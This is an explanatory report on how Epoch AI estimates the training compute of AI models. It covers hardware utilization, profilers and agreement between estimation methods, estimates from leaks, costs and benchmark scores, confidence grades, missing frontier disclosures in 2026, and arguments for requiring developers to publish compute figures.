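Developers also use "utilization" to mean several different things. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Hardware FLOPs utilization includes this repeated work, while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) leaves it out. The formula needs MFU for its result to match an operation count. "GPU utilization" can mean something else (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use for training). *Evaluating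 MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that GPU utilization can stay high while a chip waits for data and its MFU falls, so using it in the formula would overestimate compute.

A utilization figure in Epoch's database may have been calculated from a compute estimate rather than measured. The record for Llama 2-70B lists 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 and a utilization (MFU) of 0.4191975. That is exactly Epoch's compute estimate, 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed in that time at 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Epoch therefore seems to have worked backwards from its estimate, so this MFU is not independent evidence for it.

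### What utilization to assume

In 2022, Epoch suggested 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. It expected smaller models to do better because they need less communication between chips. The methods note drew on the following evidence:

| Training | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Epoch's tests of image networks on a single GPU | 30–75% |
| OpenAI's assumption for GPUs in 2018 | 33% |
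| Assumption in a draft report on AI timelines | 10% with little optimisation, 25% for large projects that try |
| GPT-3 and GShard, a Google translation model | 25% and 39% |
| Large language models trained by a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft | 43–52% |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% |

Some of these numbers are measurements and others are guesses. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which contains the calculations behind Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis, bases the 33% on the company's experience. The Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft team was trying to maximize utilization, so its results were probably higher than those of typical runs at the time.

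Epoch now gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilization for large training runs on many chips. Some recent sources give similar figures. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts well-optimised models at 35 to 45% of a chip's performance, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%. Uptime Institute also found that servers used for training were operational only 80% of the time. If a developer's chip-hours include the downtime, Uptime's 35 to 45% range falls to about 28 to 36%.

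Two developers that published measurements in 2026 reported lower utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Assuming 40% instead of 18% would have more than doubled the compute estimate. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for the longest phase it describes of a language model's training, on up to 512 A100 chips, then 14% and 8% in later phases and less than 10% in post-training. These results are closer to the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining than to Epoch's range. But two models are a small sample, and the leading companies, which can spend more on optimisation, may do better.

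EngGPT2 also shows how errors can combine. Its developers added up the compute for each phase using the utilization they had measured, and got a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Someone who knew only that the 21% phase took about 23 days on up to 512 chips might assume a utilization of 40% and calculate:

512 chips × 23 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is more than twice the developers' total for the whole model, and would wrongly place the model above Epoch's large-scale threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Using the correct 21% still gives 6.7 × 10²² FLOP for this phase alone. The remaining error comes from the chip count, because 512 was the maximum and the developers used fewer for part of the time.

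### Software profilers

In principle, a profiler could avoid these assumptions by recording the operations as a model trains. Hobbhahn tried this for Epoch with 13 image-classification networks on one Nvidia P100. Several tools counted the forward pass correctly but could not count the backward pass. Nvidia's Nsight Systems covered both, but it missed some operations and counted one operation in the VGG13 network sixteen times.

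For two of the networks, the measurements implied a utilization of about 4%, which Hobbhahn attributed to miscounting. The 30 to 75% range in Epoch's 2022 evidence comes from the same experiments, after he removed the duplicate counts. He also calculated utilization by tripling the forward-pass count and often got similar results, so the range does not depend only on the faulty profiler.

Epoch rejected profilers as a way to estimate training compute. Even an accurate profiler would have been little help with the database, because a profiler has to run while the model trains, and Epoch mostly studies models that other people have already trained.

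### How closely the two methods agree

Epoch prefers operation counting because it does not require guessing utilization, but recommends using both methods when possible. In 2022 it used both for a few models, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

OpenAI had published similar comparisons in 2018. The table recalculates five of them from OpenAI's inputs, because some of the answers OpenAI printed do not match those inputs. The largest discrepancy is for Seq2Seq, a translation model, where OpenAI printed an operation count of 7.3 × 10¹⁸ but its inputs give 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

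| Model | Operation counting (FLOP) | Hardware method (FLOP) | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
| VGG (images) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |

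OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for all of these except Deep Speech 2, for which it used 50%. At 33%, the two Deep Speech 2 estimates would differ by a factor of 1.9, so the good agreement depends partly on knowing when to use a rate other than the default. These models were also unusually well documented. Estimates for models without such documentation could have much larger errors, as Image GPT's unknown number format shows.

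The original Transformer is another useful test. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger version for 3.5 days on eight P100 chips, and used a speed of 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip:

8 chips × 3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

They described this speed as an estimate of what each chip could sustain. But Cottier and colleagues list the P100's 16-bit peak as 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and its 32-bit peak is half that, or 9.5 × 10¹². The calculation therefore assumes that the chips ran at full speed throughout. At 40% utilization, it gives 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the corrected operation count of 9.3 × 10¹⁸. OpenAI's 2018 estimate was 7.7 × 10¹⁸, which the hardware method gives at one-third utilization.

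When a paper states its training compute, Epoch usually enters that number directly. Doing so for the Transformer would give a figure about 2.5 times too high, so it is worth checking how the developers calculated a reported total before relying on it.

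## Models that disclose little, and how wrong the estimates can be

Operation counting needs a model's size and training data, and the hardware method needs its chips and training time. The companies behind the largest models now often publish none of these. Epoch AI can still estimate compute from leaks, training costs and benchmark scores, but the results are much less certain.

### Leaks, costs and data centres

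A leak usually supplies inputs for the hardware method. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Epoch AI used secondhand reports to estimate which chips OpenAI used and for how long. The arithmetic is the same as for a well-documented model, but outsiders can't check the inputs. If the number of chips and the training time could each be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of four. Uncertainty about utilization could make the error larger still.

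Epoch can also work from what a training run cost. Our World in Data lists this as a separate method, which estimates compute from the budget for using the hardware. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware method does the rest. Suppose a developer spent $10 million on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, which buys 5 million chip-hours. The H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization:

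5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At $4 an hour, the same budget would buy half as much. The estimate also depends on what the budget covered. Cottier and colleagues found that a model's whole development can take up to four times as much compute as the final run, so treating a project's full cost as the cost of that run could make the estimate up to four times too high.

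At Llama 2-70B's cost per FLOP, the estimated $40 million cost of training GPT-4 would buy about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gives a rough idea of GPT-4's scale, but it is not independent evidence, because the $40 million was itself calculated from an estimate of chip time.

The size of a developer's data centres sets a very loose upper limit on the compute it can use for training. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days and 2 × 10²⁷ in three months. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so capacity alone is weak evidence of how much compute any one training run used.

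### Reading compute off benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. The relationship is fairly predictable within one family of models and looser between families, whose designs and training data differ. Epoch AI uses it in reverse, estimating compute from scores:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4.
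2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve that relates score to compute. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the maximum.
3. Find the point on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Cross-validate the results by leaving out some of the scores and checking that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Combine the results with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

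An invented curve shows how the third step works. Let C be training compute, and suppose that the best fit for a benchmark is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀ C − 25)))

| Score | Compute read off the curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 52% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 95% | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 97% | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

Two extra points on a benchmark score add 13% to the compute estimate in the middle of the curve but more than double it near the top. A few badly worded questions could change a score by two points, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is almost useless for estimating their compute. Using many benchmarks helps if some are still hard.

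The method also assumes that the undisclosed model was trained as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer has better algorithms or data and needs only a third of the compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be three times too high. When Epoch estimated the compute of leading language models from 2024, it tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. This can't fully correct the estimate if the developer is more efficient than all those that publish compute figures.

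Reinforcement learning can cause the same error. GPT-4o scored 48% on science questions and o1 scored 77%. On the invented curve, that gap would correspond to seven times as much compute, but o1's extra training probably added less than a tenth.

Epoch advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute. Epoch derives each one from a curve that assumes such a relationship, so including them would make it look stronger than it is. They are also unsuitable for measuring how much more efficient developers have become, because the method assumes each model is as efficient as the comparison models. Researchers can filter them out using the database field that records how Epoch obtained each compute figure.

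### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch gives records one of three confidence grades, each representing a 90% interval. If the grades are accurate, about nine in ten true values lie within the grade's stated factor of the recorded value, above or below. The table shows the range each grade implies for a recorded value of 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the evidence that Our World in Data describes as typical for that grade.

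| Grade | Factor | Range for a recorded 10²⁶ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Specific technical details from a reliable source |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | 31 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ | The compute of models with similar capabilities |

If a developer said it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days, the compute estimate would earn the top grade, Confident. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the estimate would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual utilization range of 30 to 50% gives 3.5 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the developer had used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, and reached 50% utilization, the total would be 2.5 times the central estimate and still within the Confident range.

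The boundary between the lower grades is less clear. According to the table, a detailed leak about the number of chips makes an estimate Likely. Yet Epoch AI's example of a Speculative record is GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it estimated from secondhand reports. Two estimates with similar evidence could therefore have different grades.

The Speculative range covers a factor of about 1,000, which is too wide to settle most legal questions. A model recorded at 10²⁶ FLOP could have used less than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ or far more than the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. The estimate is still informative, because if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about an 86% chance of exceeding the European threshold but only an even chance of exceeding the Californian one. The whole range is above the European threshold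 only if the recorded value is above 3 × 10²⁵ for a Confident record, 10²⁶ for a Likely one and 3.1 × 10²⁶ for a Speculative one.

Each record has a single grade for training compute, parameters and training data size, based on the least certain of the three that Epoch has filled in. A model whose developer reported its exact compute could be graded Speculative because Epoch had to guess the amount of data. Dropping all Speculative records therefore discards some good compute figures. The record's notes are a better guide to how Epoch reached a particular number.

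### Random error and shared bias

Random errors largely cancel out across many models, so a database of rough estimates can still give a fairly precise growth rate. If 100 Speculative estimates had independent errors, the 90% interval for their average on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of 31 for a single estimate.

Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel out. A constant bias would leave the growth rate unchanged, because it would raise or lower every year's figures by the same factor. A bias that grows over time would distort it. Suppose that the estimates were correct on average in 2022 but three times too high by 2026, while true compute grew fourfold each year. The apparent growth would be:

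4 × 3^(1/4) ≈ 5.3 times a year

The apparent doubling time would be 5 months instead of 6. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of roughly 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A drift of this size could move the result from the bottom of that interval to above its centre.

Changes in Epoch's assumptions could produce such a drift. In their 2022 trends paper, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10% utilization, well below the 30 or 40% that their own methods note recommended. They also guessed the chip from the year of publication when a paper's authors couldn't tell them which one was used. If early records still used 10% where the true figure was 30%, their compute estimates would be a third of the true value, and adding recent models with the correct utilization would make growth look too fast.

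Sevilla and colleagues also tried several definitions of a "large-scale" model and found that the trend hardly changed. This test can't reveal a bias in the compute estimates, though, because they used the same estimates each time.

### What is missing in late 2026

The most serious problem at the end of 2026 is that many important models have no estimate at all. Ritchie (2026) reported in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models in Our World in Data's chart of notable models lacked a compute figure. On a separate timeline of leading models, none had a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year had even a rough estimate by Epoch.

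In May 2025, Epoch did not expect missing values to matter much for its forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, 44 of which had known training compute. The number with known compute had been growing by 18% a year, and the total by 12%. If both trends continued, the share with known compute would rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030 (140 of 155 models). Ritchie's count suggests that disclosure at the frontier has instead got worse, though the count covers notable models from all years.

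The same report forecast how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as in the past. It counted each base model once, however many versions the developer later made from it.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
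|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch estimated to be above the threshold. Epoch has estimates for so few later models that the database can't show which scenario is closest. A low count could mean that few models crossed the threshold or that few developers disclosed enough for Epoch to tell.

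Missing estimates also affect which training run is listed as the largest. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Either growth slowed or larger runs took place without a public estimate. The low end of Grok 4's range is above 10²⁶ FLOP only if its estimate is graded Confident, rather than Likely or Speculative.

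### Anthropic's statement

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them considerably less. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, said that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

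Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss can't replace the missing compute figures, because it falls with better algorithms or data as well as with more compute.

One outside estimate did come down. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in an 8-bit format, based partly on Anthropic's prices and the cost of running a model that size. After the announcement, Nesov considered a total about a quarter as large, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, half as much hardware and about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and thought that the more capable Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

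Kaplan's statement does not show that Epoch's estimates were wrong. The limit applies to "most" models and gives no total for any one of them, so nobody can check it against individual records. Epoch had also published estimates for almost none of the past year's leading models. Even if it had recorded 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them and labeled the estimate Speculative, that label would have allowed for a true value as low as 10²⁵ FLOP.

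The statement does support the concern about benchmark scores. If Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute, a curve fitted to less efficient models would have greatly overestimated Claude's training compute. The statement also makes Epoch's median forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 look less likely, since one of the leading developers had trained few such models.

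In backslashN's view, the news weakened proposals for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, clusters too small to be monitored could train dangerous models sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

### Whether developers should have to publish

Epoch AI had earlier used an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, to ask researchers to report their compute voluntarily, and offered a calculator to help them. In December 2026, Bachler, Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina went further in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, arguing that AI companies should have to publish the compute figure for each model.

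Their main argument is that compute figures would help to show how fast AI could advance. If progress comes mostly from using more compute, export controls, local opposition to data centres, and shortages of chips and electricity could slow it down. If it comes mostly from better methods, these limits matter much less and governments may have little time to react. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't show which is the case, because they assume a fixed relationship between compute and capability. The companies already have the numbers, and Ritchie notes that they need them for reports to regulators.

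Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose training compute. A compute total next to a benchmark score would show competitors how efficiently a company trains its models, and perhaps how much it could gain by spending more on compute. Companies could protect some of that information by rounding the total. A total rounded to the nearest power of ten is off by a factor of 3.2 at most, which makes it about as precise as an estimate Epoch grades Confident and far better than no estimate.

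Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company divides its compute between uses, though this division does not reveal how much compute went into a particular model. It also describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal data, which could let outsiders verify sensitive figures without publishing them.

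Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that a FLOP on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new chip. The first problem is real. Even Anthropic's one-line statement left readers unsure whether it included reinforcement learning until McCandlish clarified it. A reporting rule would have to specify whether to count post-training, synthetic data and failed runs, and require companies to report the number format. But by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, including all of a model's development would raise its total by a factor of four at most, much less than the factor of 31 that Epoch allows for a Speculative record.
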